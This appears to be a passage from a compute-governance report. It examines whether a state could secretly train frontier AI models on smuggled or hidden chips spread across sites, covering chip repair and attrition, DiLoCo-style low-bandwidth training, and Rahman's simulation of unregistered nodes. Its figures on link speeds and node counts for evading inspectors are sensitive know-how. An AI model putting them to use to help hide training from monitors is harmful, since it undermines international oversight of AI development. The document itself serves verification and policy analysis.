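A state under export controls cannot send faulty Nvidia chips back, but the chips can still be repaired. In July 2025, Reuters found around a dozen small companies in China that fix banned chips, mostly H100s (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). One repairs up to 200 chips a month for about 10% of the original price, and another has a test area with 256 servers to imitate a data centre (The Decoder, *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*). Industry sources told Reuters that many of the chips had run nonstop for years and that failure rates were high. A third company claims up to 500 repairs a month (TechRadar, *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*).

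These claims allow a rough check on the failure rate. The two companies together would repair at most 8,400 chips a year, and twelve companies at 500 a month would repair 72,000. Those volumes equal between 2% and 19% a year of the 378,000 to 466,000 smuggled chips estimated for the end of 2025. The lower figure leaves out most of the repair market, the upper one probably overstates it, and some of the repaired chips will have entered China before the ban. Most importantly, these are broken chips that somebody expected to fix, so if most repairs succeed, the permanent loss is much smaller than the repair volume.

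The owner can also take apart servers with failed chips and use the working chips to repair other servers. At a failure rate of 9% a year, only about 49% of eight-chip servers would still have all their chips working after one year (e^(−8 × 0.09) ≈ 0.49), so an owner who retired a server whenever one chip failed would lose about half the cluster. Moving the working chips into complete servers keeps the loss at about 9%. The formula for N(t) assumes that the owner does this.

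Running chips at lower power reduces heat and voltage, both of which affect failures. How much longer the chips would last is unknown, but the attrition formula gives an upper limit on the gain. At 9% attrition a year, a stock averages 91.5% of its starting size over two years. Even if gentler running prevented every permanent failure, it would add only 9% to the compute over that period, so slowing the chips by more than about 8.5% would reduce total compute. Over five years, the break-even slowdown is about 19%. A programme in a hurry would therefore run its chips at close to full speed.

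IFP attributes the poorer reliability of Huawei's Ascend chips to software problems, which interrupt training runs but do not destroy chips. China can also replace failed Ascend chips from its own factories, unless inspectors are counting the chips that leave those factories.

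## Training across separate sites with little communication

A hidden programme may spread its chips across several sites because no single site has enough power or because a large site is easier to find. Ordinary training does not work across such sites, since the chips would have to exchange far more data than normal long-distance links can carry. Since 2023, researchers have cut the necessary traffic by a factor of a thousand or more. In March 2026, a group published a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of MIRI's proposed ceiling.

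### Why ordinary training needs one place

Suppose each site trains its own replica of the model on different text. In ordinary training the sites, like the 100 servers in the utilization section, average their corrections after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters in 16-bit format, each correction comes to

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits.

A standard 400 Gbps data-centre link carries 200 GB in 4 seconds. A 100 Mbps internet connection takes 16,000 seconds, or almost four and a half hours. The sites then compute for perhaps a few seconds before they have to exchange another 200 GB.

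DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 training steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If computers exchanged a 32-bit value for each of its 671 billion parameters at every step, over home connections with an upload speed of 60 Mbps, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Distance also adds a delay. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the online publication Transformer, notes that data in fibre-optic cables moves at two thirds of the speed of light, so a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 km. That delay is negligible next to an exchange lasting seconds or hours, so for replicas at separate sites the capacity of the link matters much more than its length.

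### Working alone between exchanges

Sites can spend less of their time communicating by exchanging data less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. The chips compute only 6% of the time if the sites exchange after every step, but 97% of the time if they exchange after every 500 steps. However, the replicas drift apart between exchanges because each one learns from different text.

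Researchers have tried versions of this for decades. In local SGD, which Stich analysed in 2018, each site trains its own replica for a number of steps and the sites then average their parameters. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of training by many small corrections.) DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, adds a second stage of correction. One round goes as follows:

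1. All sites start from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps, with a normal training method.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is the pseudo-gradient, which sums up all the changes the site has made in that round.
4. The sites send each other their pseudo-gradients and average them.
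5. A second training method, the outer optimizer, uses the average to change the shared starting parameters. All sites begin the next round from the result.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters and Δ for the averaged pseudo-gradient:

**Δ = average over sites of (θ at the start − θ at the site)**

**new θ = θ at the start − α × Δ**

Here α is the outer learning rate, which sets how far each outer update moves the parameters. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07. With α = 1 the new value is 0.93, the same as averaging the parameters, so this version is the same as local SGD. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each outer update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum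 greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging.

Epoch AI notes that the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. Larger projects have used a more cautious 24 to 100.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each exchange still sends the entire model at once. At 1 Gbps, the sites in the 200 GB example would stop for 27 minutes after every round. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep computing. With 24 fragments and a round of 24 steps, the sites exchange one fragment of about 8 GB at each step. The averaged result arrives a step or two late, which does little harm to training.

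### Failed sites and mixed chips

Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each site trains without pause and sends its fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors and carries out the outer update. The program can go ahead once one site's fragments arrive, though it waits briefly for the others. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails drops out of the average. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the current state from another site and resumes training.

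Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with simulated failures at a rate of one interruption per chip per year, close to that of the worst job in the previous section's failure table. With 150,000 chips, a single cluster that could shrink and regrow around failures did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 98% for eight independent groups. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 58% and 88%. Model quality hardly changed; a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8% on text tests after training in eight groups under the heavier failures, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training without failures.

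Splitting a run therefore recovers some of the time lost to interruptions. The utilization figures from real runs already reflect that lost time, so the gain offsets part of L, the loss from splitting.

A stock of chips collected over several years may include different generations that run at different speeds. Google's team trained a small model on eight groups of chips, half from one TPU generation and half from another. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of random variation. The chips worked 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others, and all the time with the new method. The model scored about the same either way. The gap between an A100 and an H100 is much wider, so the test does not show how well the method would work with those chips. It should still do better than the pairing in the utilization section, which lost half its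 speed.

In another experiment, a run used four groups of chips throughout and 16 groups for part of the time. It finished in 62% of the original time with no loss of quality. A programme could use the same method to add chips as it acquires them.

Adding sites gives a less than proportional benefit, however, because the pseudo-gradients of different sites point in almost perpendicular directions. Averaging them divides their length by the square root of the number of sites, so the average across 16 sites is only a quarter as long as one site's pseudo-gradient. Google's researchers partly correct for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, but their models were still slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight. "How much compute is lost by splitting a run" estimates this loss.

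### Compressing the updates

Sites can also send less at each exchange, most simply by rounding the numbers. When Google's team cut each value in the pseudo-gradient from 16 bits to 4, the model's error on new text rose by only 0.09%. At 2 bits, it rose by 32%.

SparseLoCo goes much further by leaving out most of the values. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced the method, and the 72-billion-parameter model used it. Each site divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. A value takes 2 bits and its position in the block takes another 12, so the compression is

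(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146.

Without error feedback, discarding 98% of the update would ruin the training. Each site keeps a record of what it did not send, multiplies it by 0.95 and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient before choosing the largest values again. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.2 every round and a value has to reach 0.5 to be sent. In the first round, the site holds back the 0.2. In the second, it has 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39, still too small. In the third, it has 0.2 + 0.37 = 0.57 and sends it. Most small changes therefore arrive late instead of being lost. Error feedback is probably also why SparseLoCo works with 2-bit values, although Google's simpler compression did not.

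The 146-fold saving is relative to 32-bit numbers. Compared with the 16-bit update of 200 GB, the saving is 73-fold, which leaves 2.7 GB to send. The next table shows how long one site takes to send this, and the average time per training step if the sites exchange updates every 20 or 50 steps.

| Link speed | 200 GB, uncompressed | 2.7 GB, compressed | Per step, exchanging every 20 steps | Per step, exchanging every 50 steps |
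| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gbps | 4 s | 0.05 s | 0.003 s | 0.001 s |
| 10 Gbps | 2.7 min | 2.2 s | 0.11 s | 0.04 s |
| 1 Gbps | 27 min | 22 s | 1.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 100 Mbps | 4.4 hours | 3.6 min | 11 s | 4.4 s |

Ordinary training takes the time in the second column at every step. Over a 100 Mbps connection, compression and less frequent exchanges together cut this from 4.4 hours per step to between 4 and 11 seconds. These times cover only sending. In SparseLoCo, each site also downloads every other site's update, so with ten sites, each receives nine times as much data as it sends.

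Researchers are still working on how sites exchange parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with an approximate one, which sites can reach by mixing their parameters piece by piece while they compute. The tests used models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Splitting one model between sites

All these methods require each site to hold the whole model. Training a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 TB of memory for the parameters and their running averages, at 12 bytes per parameter, while a server with eight H100s has 640 GB. Owners of such small sites can instead divide the layers between sites, like the assembly-line arrangement engineers use inside clusters.

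Splitting a model's layers between sites takes much more communication than training a full replica at each site with SparseLoCo. Suppose each of two servers has eight H100s and holds half of the layers. At 30% of peak speed, they process about 7,900 tokens per second. For every token, the first server must send the second an intermediate result, which in a model of this size is about 8,000 numbers, or 16 KB. That requires a continuous flow of about 1 Gbps, and the corrections need as much again in the other direction. If each server could hold a full replica and used SparseLoCo, it would send only about 7 Mbps on average. Splitting the layers between two sites with 10,000 H100s each would require about 1,300 Gbps in each direction.

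Larger models suffer less from this, because the intermediate results grow in proportion to the network's width while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Pluralis Research compressed the intermediate results up to 100-fold and trained a model with 8 billion parameters across separate machines. Kryś and colleagues still consider it an open question whether this kind of splitting can achieve savings like DiLoCo's. A state whose sites each hold hundreds of chips does not need to split a model this way.

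### The runs so far

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was among the first large models to come out of this work. It used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates on up to 14 servers. Nous Research trained Consilience with a method that exchanges heavily reduced updates at every step. *Covenant-72B*, by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (March 2026), describes the training of the model of that name as the largest such run at the time. The table also includes two runs by Google. Unless the table states otherwise, scores are on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects on which guessing yields 25%. The FLOP figures come from the simple counting rule, except for INTELLECT-1's.

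| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Result | Conventional training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers (112 H100s) | 33% | 42% (Llama 2-7B, 8 × 10^22 FLOP) |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved contributors | 24% | 42% (Llama 2-7B) |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | 67% | 66% (LLM360 K2, 5.5 × 10^23; Llama 2-70B, 8.4 × 10^23) |
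| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 groups of chips | 69.8% on text tests | 70.1%, same data |
| Google's four-region run | 12 billion | not published | 4 regions of the United States | not published | not published |

The early results were poor. Consilience did no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 fell well short of a smaller model from 2023. Covenant-72B matched conventional models of its size on MMLU but scored lower on other tests. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 81%, compared with 83% for K2 and 84% for Llama 2-70B.

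These comparisons are weak evidence of how much compute is wasted by splitting training across sites, because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B used a newer collection of web text than Llama 2, and better text raises scores at the same FLOP. Google's comparison is cleaner because its models trained on identical data, but they were small. In one series of Google's tests, the split runs scored slightly worse than ordinary training on small amounts of text but better on larger amounts, which is encouraging for scaling up the method.

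Each Covenant participant had at least eight B200s. They trained for 20 minutes (30 inner steps) and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips were computing 82% of the time, with 8.3 minutes of exchange after every 38 minutes of computing. Covenant's settings imply that the B200s reached about 24% of their 16-bit peak while they were computing. That is normal for a large run, so the slow links between participants did not slow the servers between exchanges.

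The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report are too slow for their reported timings. They give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, so uploading it would take 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take ten minutes. Neither fits into 70 seconds. At these speeds, and without overlap between computing and exchange, the chips would have been computing only about 62% of the time. The reported timings for a smaller test with 8 billion parameters show the same mismatch. If the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger, the downloads would take about 75 seconds. The 94.5% figure therefore probably describes participants with several gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre but much faster than a home connection.

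*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gbps between regions, which existing connections between data centres can provide, and that the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In simulation, training across eight data centres required 0.84 Gbps instead of 198 Gbps.

Covenant-72B would have been illegal under MIRI's proposal even though its training compute stayed below the ceiling. It used 48 times the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Each participant would also have exceeded the limits for an unregistered cluster, because a server with eight B200s has about 18 H100e and 1,536 GB of memory.

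### Reinforcement learning

Post-training by reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training because only the parameter updates require heavy communication. Sites that generate attempts at a task send back only the text and scores, which take up a few kilobytes for a thousand-token attempt.

Kryś and colleagues say that the ratio of forward passes (running the model) to backward passes (working out corrections) can easily reach 1,000 to 1. Epoch AI says that in the simplest setup the ratio of operations is the same as in pre-training. The two statements probably count different things. Writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand forward passes, but a single backward pass covers the finished text. Writing is inference, so limited memory bandwidth also makes it slower than its FLOP count suggests.

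The sites that write attempts still need regular copies of the improved model. A copy of a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 GB, which takes 27 minutes to send at 1 Gbps. Developers avoid waiting for each copy by letting the sites use an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, which post-trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines wrote attempts, and together they used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although it is unclear whether the spread-out training was the cause.

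This matters for MIRI's lower limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, because small sites can contribute to post-training even if they could not hold a replica for pre-training. How much this adds to the risk is hard to judge. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning is "something we don't understand as well".

### Volunteer networks and states

Kryś and colleagues distinguish *distributed* training, which uses several distant sites under one central coordinator, from *decentralized* training, which uses chips contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained at several data centres, is an example of distributed training, and they class INTELLECT-1 as decentralized. Both kinds of training rely on the same technical advances. A state with hidden chips at ten sites would be doing distributed training, but most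 of the public evidence about slow links comes from decentralized projects.

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of the largest runs of any kind grew about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years.

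The supply of chips makes Epoch AI doubt that this will happen within the decade, though it expects the technical obstacles to be overcome. Sending only a quarter of the values in each update, at 4-bit precision, would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1. Developers normally increase the training text in proportion to the size of the model, so such a run could use about 64 times as much compute. Streaming could add another factor of four. Together these would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, if the methods combine as well as Epoch AI hopes.

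Volunteers would still have to bring enough hardware. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that speed for 100 days would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to the compute used to train the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would build a data centre that could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI expects that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Large companies have no reason to join, because they can build more efficient data centres.

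The starting point may be even lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI put the speed of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but the settings of the Covenant-72B run imply that 20 participants trained at about 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figure is close to the peak 8-bit speed of the participants' chips, so it may not account for the chips running below peak.

None of this limits a state that already owns its chips. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier examples have a 16-bit peak 40 times higher than Folding@home's record. In about four and a half hours, they would perform as many operations as the whole Covenant-72B run, assuming 30% utilization and no loss from splitting. The state also wouldn't need to check work from strangers. Covenant's organisers had to score each contribution for errors and cheating, and on average they used the work of only 17 of the 24 participants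 active at any time. A state can also choose a few large sites instead of many small ones, which means fewer replicas and a smaller loss of quality.

Large sites do need faster links than Covenant's participants had, because they finish their steps sooner while the update stays the same size. Suppose the 100,000 chips sit at ten sites and train a dense model with 100 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 processed about 63 million tokens per step. With the same number here, each site handles 6.3 million and needs about 1.3 seconds for a step. The links would have to carry the following:

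- Ordinary training would send 200 GB from each site every 1.3 seconds, or about 1,260 Gbps.
- With SparseLoCo and 30 steps between exchanges, each site would have 38 seconds to send 2.7 GB and receive nine times as much. That takes about 5 Gbps if the chips compute during the exchange.

If the chips had to wait for the exchange instead, they would pause for about two seconds in every 40 with a 100 Gbps link.

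A programme using 5 Gbps per site would need no new fibre-optic cable. This weakens an argument that Transformer published in 2025, citing the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They thought hidden training across sites was unlikely, partly because it would need huge amounts of new cable, and inspectors could easily notice the construction. It is still true that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, and that the chips are expensive and hard to buy unnoticed, as they also argued.

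The public demonstrations are much smaller than what such a state could attempt. At 30% utilization, 100,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, nearly 2,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Companies have trained larger models across several data centres, but they may have relied on much faster connections. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to link its sites with fibre. An inspector should therefore assume that slow links would not prevent a run near 10^24 FLOP, and that they might delay one a thousand times larger, though this is unproven.

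## How much compute is lost by splitting a run

A state that divided 100,000 hidden chips among ten large halls would probably lose about a fifth of their useful compute. A network of hundreds of tiny sites would lose three quarters or more. Most public estimates of this loss, L in the formula, are based on a few experiments on small models. The most complete attempt to extend those experiments to large runs is Rahman's computer simulation, which appeared in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

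Rahman chose harsh conditions. Each site, which he calls a node, stays within MIRI's limit of 16 H100e, has a 100 Mbps internet connection, and can train for at most 740 days. "The longest training run worth doing" derives the 740-day limit.

### The factors in Rahman's model

Rahman starts from the operations that the chips perform on training and reduces them in two steps:

**local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η**

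**quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ**

The efficiency factor η (eta) is the compute a single cluster would need divided by the compute the split run uses to get the same result. If η is 0.8, the split run performs 10 FLOP for every 8 that a single cluster would need, so η corresponds to 1 − L. η is the product of up to four factors.

| Factor | What causes the loss | Value in Rahman's model |
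| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare exchange | nodes take many steps between exchanges and work from outdated parameters | 0.90–0.98 |
| Compression | nodes send shortened, slightly inaccurate updates | 0.99 |
| Divergence of replicas | nodes learn from different text and their updates partly cancel out | 0.15–0.90 |
| Compressed activations | nodes that share one model shorten the intermediate results they pass on | about 0.56 with eight nodes per model, on cautious assumptions |

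The fourth factor applies only when a model is too big for one node and must be split across several. When nodes exchange data infrequently, Rahman uses a factor of 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α gets smaller as the model grows. A model with 250 billion parameters has an α of about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps loses about 9% of the compute.

Divergence causes by far the largest loss. Rahman compares it to two replicas descending parallel valleys separated by a hill, so the average of their positions lies on the hill. In his configuration for matching Llama 3.1-405B, 625 nodes exchange updates every 19 steps and η is 0.15. Infrequent exchange contributes a factor of 0.94 and compression a factor of 0.99, which leaves 0.15 ÷ (0.94 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16 for divergence.

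The penalty χ (chi) applies to models that are too small for their training compute. Each amount of compute has a best split between model size and amount of training text, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 with the formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law. A developer with a single large cluster can choose the best model size. A small node has to hold the whole model in its own memory, so it trains a smaller model on far more text than is worthwhile, a practice called overtraining.

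### What the nodes could train

Rahman's simulator searched for the cheapest hardware that reaches each target. The table shows his results and the number of operations performed, which is the local-equivalent compute divided by η. The GH200 is an Nvidia chip with the H100's peak speed and up to 144 GB of memory.

| Target | Hardware | Parameters | η | Operations performed | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Cost |
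| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 nodes of 16 H100s | 91 billion | 0.80 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 nodes of 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.60 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 nodes of 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.37 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 nodes of 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.26 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
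| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 nodes of 50 A100s | 250 billion | 0.15 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 nodes of 16 H100s, in pairs | 180 billion | 0.42 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 | 4,706 nodes of 16 H100s, in pairs | 180 billion | 0.39 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The costs cover chips, servers and networking, but not staff or electricity. Rahman concludes that small unregistered nodes could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. MIRI calls the price of reaching 10^26 FLOP "unappealing, but not prohibitive". The last columns show that returns fall quickly. Between the 10^25 and 10^26 rows, the cost rises more than a hundredfold, but the quality-adjusted compute rises only about threefold.

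Rahman says that even six months instead of two years would be enough to exceed the thresholds by wide margins. That is true of his larger configurations measured against MIRI's ceiling, but not of the smallest. Its two nodes would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in six months, so the owner would need more nodes.

Such a run also crosses a legal threshold sooner than the table implies. Scher and colleagues count every operation a run performs, whether or not the training benefits from it. By that count, the 625 nodes pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, although Rahman lists them at 3.8 × 10^25. An inspector checking whether a run crossed a threshold should therefore set the loss, L, to zero. L matters when estimating how good the resulting model could be.

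### The chip speed behind the table

Multiplying out the first row shows what speed Rahman assumes. Two nodes have 32 H100s, each with an 8-bit peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 740 days are 6.39 × 10^7 seconds:

32 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 6.39 × 10^7 × 0.80 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The row lists 1.3 × 10^24, which is 40% of that. The ratio is also 39% to 40% in the other four rows where each node holds a whole model. Utilization is one of the simulator's adjustable settings, so he almost certainly set it to 40%.

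For the A100 nodes, which train in 16-bit, 40% utilization is near the top of the range of published runs. For the 8-bit nodes it is too high, because it implies about 790 TFLOP/s per H100, while the Megatron benchmark in the utilization section reached 368 and DeepSeek-V3's run averaged about 330. At the central value of 30% of the 16-bit peak, an H100 delivers about 300 TFLOP/s, and two nodes would perform 6 × 10^23 operations in 740 days. Seven nodes would perform about 2.1 × 10^24 and, at the η of 0.60 that Rahman gives for that number of nodes, would roughly match his first row at a cost of about $6 million. That is still a small sum, so the correction matters little to the policy question, but every 8-bit row in which a node holds a whole model understates the cost by a factor of two or more.

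The last two rows have the opposite problem. The same calculation gives 2.7% of the 8-bit peak, or about 53 TFLOP/s per chip. In these rows, two nodes share one model, and the first node has to send its intermediate results for every token to the second over the internet. At the implied speed, each pair processes about 1,600 tokens per second. A 100 Mbps link carries 12.5 MB per second, or about 8 KB per token at that speed, but the uncompressed results for a model of this size would be roughly 20 KB per token. The link is therefore the likely bottleneck, and the chips spend most of their time waiting.

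Rahman also simulated a run at 10 Mbps, and the result supports this explanation. The chips reach only 0.4% of peak, and the link again carries about 10 KB per token. If the chips were the limit, a slower link would not have reduced their speed sevenfold.

The $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP therefore buys mostly idle hardware. The same 75,000 H100s in one place, at 30% of their 16-bit peak, would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 740 days, 14 times as much. Better methods for sharing a model between sites could reduce the waste. In *Orion-100B*, its own account of training at the scale of 100 billion parameters, Macrocosmos reports that it can divide a model into many stages without a significant loss of speed. It has not yet shown that this works with mixed or unreliable hardware, which it names as future work.

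### Faster links reduce the loss

Rahman repeated the search for 10^25 FLOP with different internet connections.

| Link speed | Nodes | Steps between exchanges | η | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 (in pairs) | 4 | 0.42 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbps | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | $13 million |

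A single cluster running at the same chip speed would need about 200 H100s, or $10 million of hardware. Splitting the run therefore triples the cost at 100 Mbps, as Rahman says, but adds only about 30% at 1 Gbps.

The 1 Gbps row has eight times as many nodes as the two-node run in the main table, with a model of the same size, yet it loses slightly less. Its nodes exchange updates every two steps instead of every 18. The formula for rare exchange accounts for only a few per cent of that difference, so the loss from divergence must also shrink when replicas exchange more often, since they have less time to drift apart. The number of sites alone therefore does not determine L.

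The steep rise at the slow end is useful for monitoring declared chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a cap on the traffic between servers, and suggest a limit of 1 to 10 Mbps for data centres that claim to run only finished models. They tried to get around the cap with DiLoCo on two servers, exchanging updates every 500 steps. That reduced the traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but they conclude that the cap still worked. Such a cap would not apply to hidden chips.

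### Overtraining and the supply of text

The penalty χ lowers the 625-node run from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^25, but part of that reduction looks like double counting. Rahman lists the run as overtrained 26-fold. Using 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 250 billion parameters corresponds to about 166 trillion tokens, or 665 per parameter. Dividing 665 by about 26 tokens per parameter, which is close to the optimum in later work on the Chinchilla law, gives Rahman's ratio. The same calculation reproduces the ratios in all the other rows of Rahman's table.

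Rahman's ratio thus includes the tokens whose effect the run lost through divergence, even though η has already removed them from the local-equivalent compute. If only the remaining 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP are counted, the model is overtrained about fourfold. Other rows suggest a χ of around 0.75 for that ratio, which would make the run worth nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice his figure.

Rahman himself calls the penalty too pessimistic for moderate overtraining, for a different reason. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model takes less compute to run, and the compute most models use in service is within a factor of ten of what their training used.

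The amount of text is a more serious obstacle. Rahman acknowledges that he assumes enough good text to avoid repetition, and estimates that the largest runs in his table need tens of trillions of tokens. But the number of operations implies 166 trillion tokens for the 625-node run and about 235 trillion for the 10^26 run. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on roughly 15.6 trillion. A programme with that much text would have to go through it more than ten times, and repeated text teaches a model less each time. The largest rows in the table therefore probably overstate the model's quality, even if the chips could perform the operations.

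### How far the evidence reaches

Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, but his table goes up to 250 billion parameters and thousands of nodes. By his own account, he extrapolates 10- to 300-fold in model size and up to 250-fold in the number of replicas.

For divergence he relied on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Epoch AI used the same experiments for a simpler estimate. Going from one node to eight required 1.5 times as many FLOP, which is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 nodes would need six times as many FLOP as one node. Both figures fit a rule in which the FLOP needed grow in proportion to the number of nodes raised to the power 0.195.

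| Nodes | Useful share by Epoch AI's trend | Useful share in Rahman's table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 7 | 68% | 60% |
| 34 | 50% | 37% |
| 101 | 41% | 26% |
| 625 | 29% | 15% |

Rahman's figures are lower throughout, and the gap widens with the number of nodes. Rahman has answered the charge that he extrapolates too far by saying that his assumptions beyond the tested range are mostly pessimistic. The lower figures are consistent with this but confirm it only weakly, because both estimates rest on the same experiments. Doubts about adding more nodes predate both estimates. *OpenDiLoCo*, a 2024 replication that trained a model across two continents and four countries, examined how efficiency changes with the number of participants and found the method useful only in specific situations.

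Rahman also considers Covenant-72B, which appeared after he had built the simulator, a successful test of it. Its compression was 146-fold rather than the 16-fold he had assumed, so he raised his default. He also notes that it matched Llama 2-70B with far fewer tokens, though its newer training text could hide a considerable loss from splitting the run. Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence for his assumptions about compression and idle time than for the divergence factor, which mostly determines η.

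The estimate for sharing a model between nodes is especially uncertain. With eight nodes per model, cautious assumptions would cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-node network by 49% compared with his best guess. His table uses only pairs of nodes, which send results across one boundary instead of seven, so the same assumptions would cut the figure for pairs by roughly 8%.

Rahman accepts that his exact values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP, but maintains that distributed training can cross the thresholds. The evidence supports him for the lower thresholds, but he has no comparable evidence for 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, his model needs only a handful of replicas, which is within the tested range, and Covenant-72B has already come within a factor of about two of that threshold.

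### A limit on memory

Nodes with a lot of memory do better in Rahman's model because they can hold larger AI models, so MIRI added the 1,280 GB memory cap to its definition of a cluster. The definition already covered chips that work together over a network or have links faster than 25 Gbps between servers. But without the cap, inspectors who found one small node would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger network.

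MIRI says the cap nearly doubles the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's paper gives a smaller increase in cost, about 50% for 10^25 FLOP, and explains that the fivefold figure is for a model of equal quality. The cap reduces the largest model that fits in one unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

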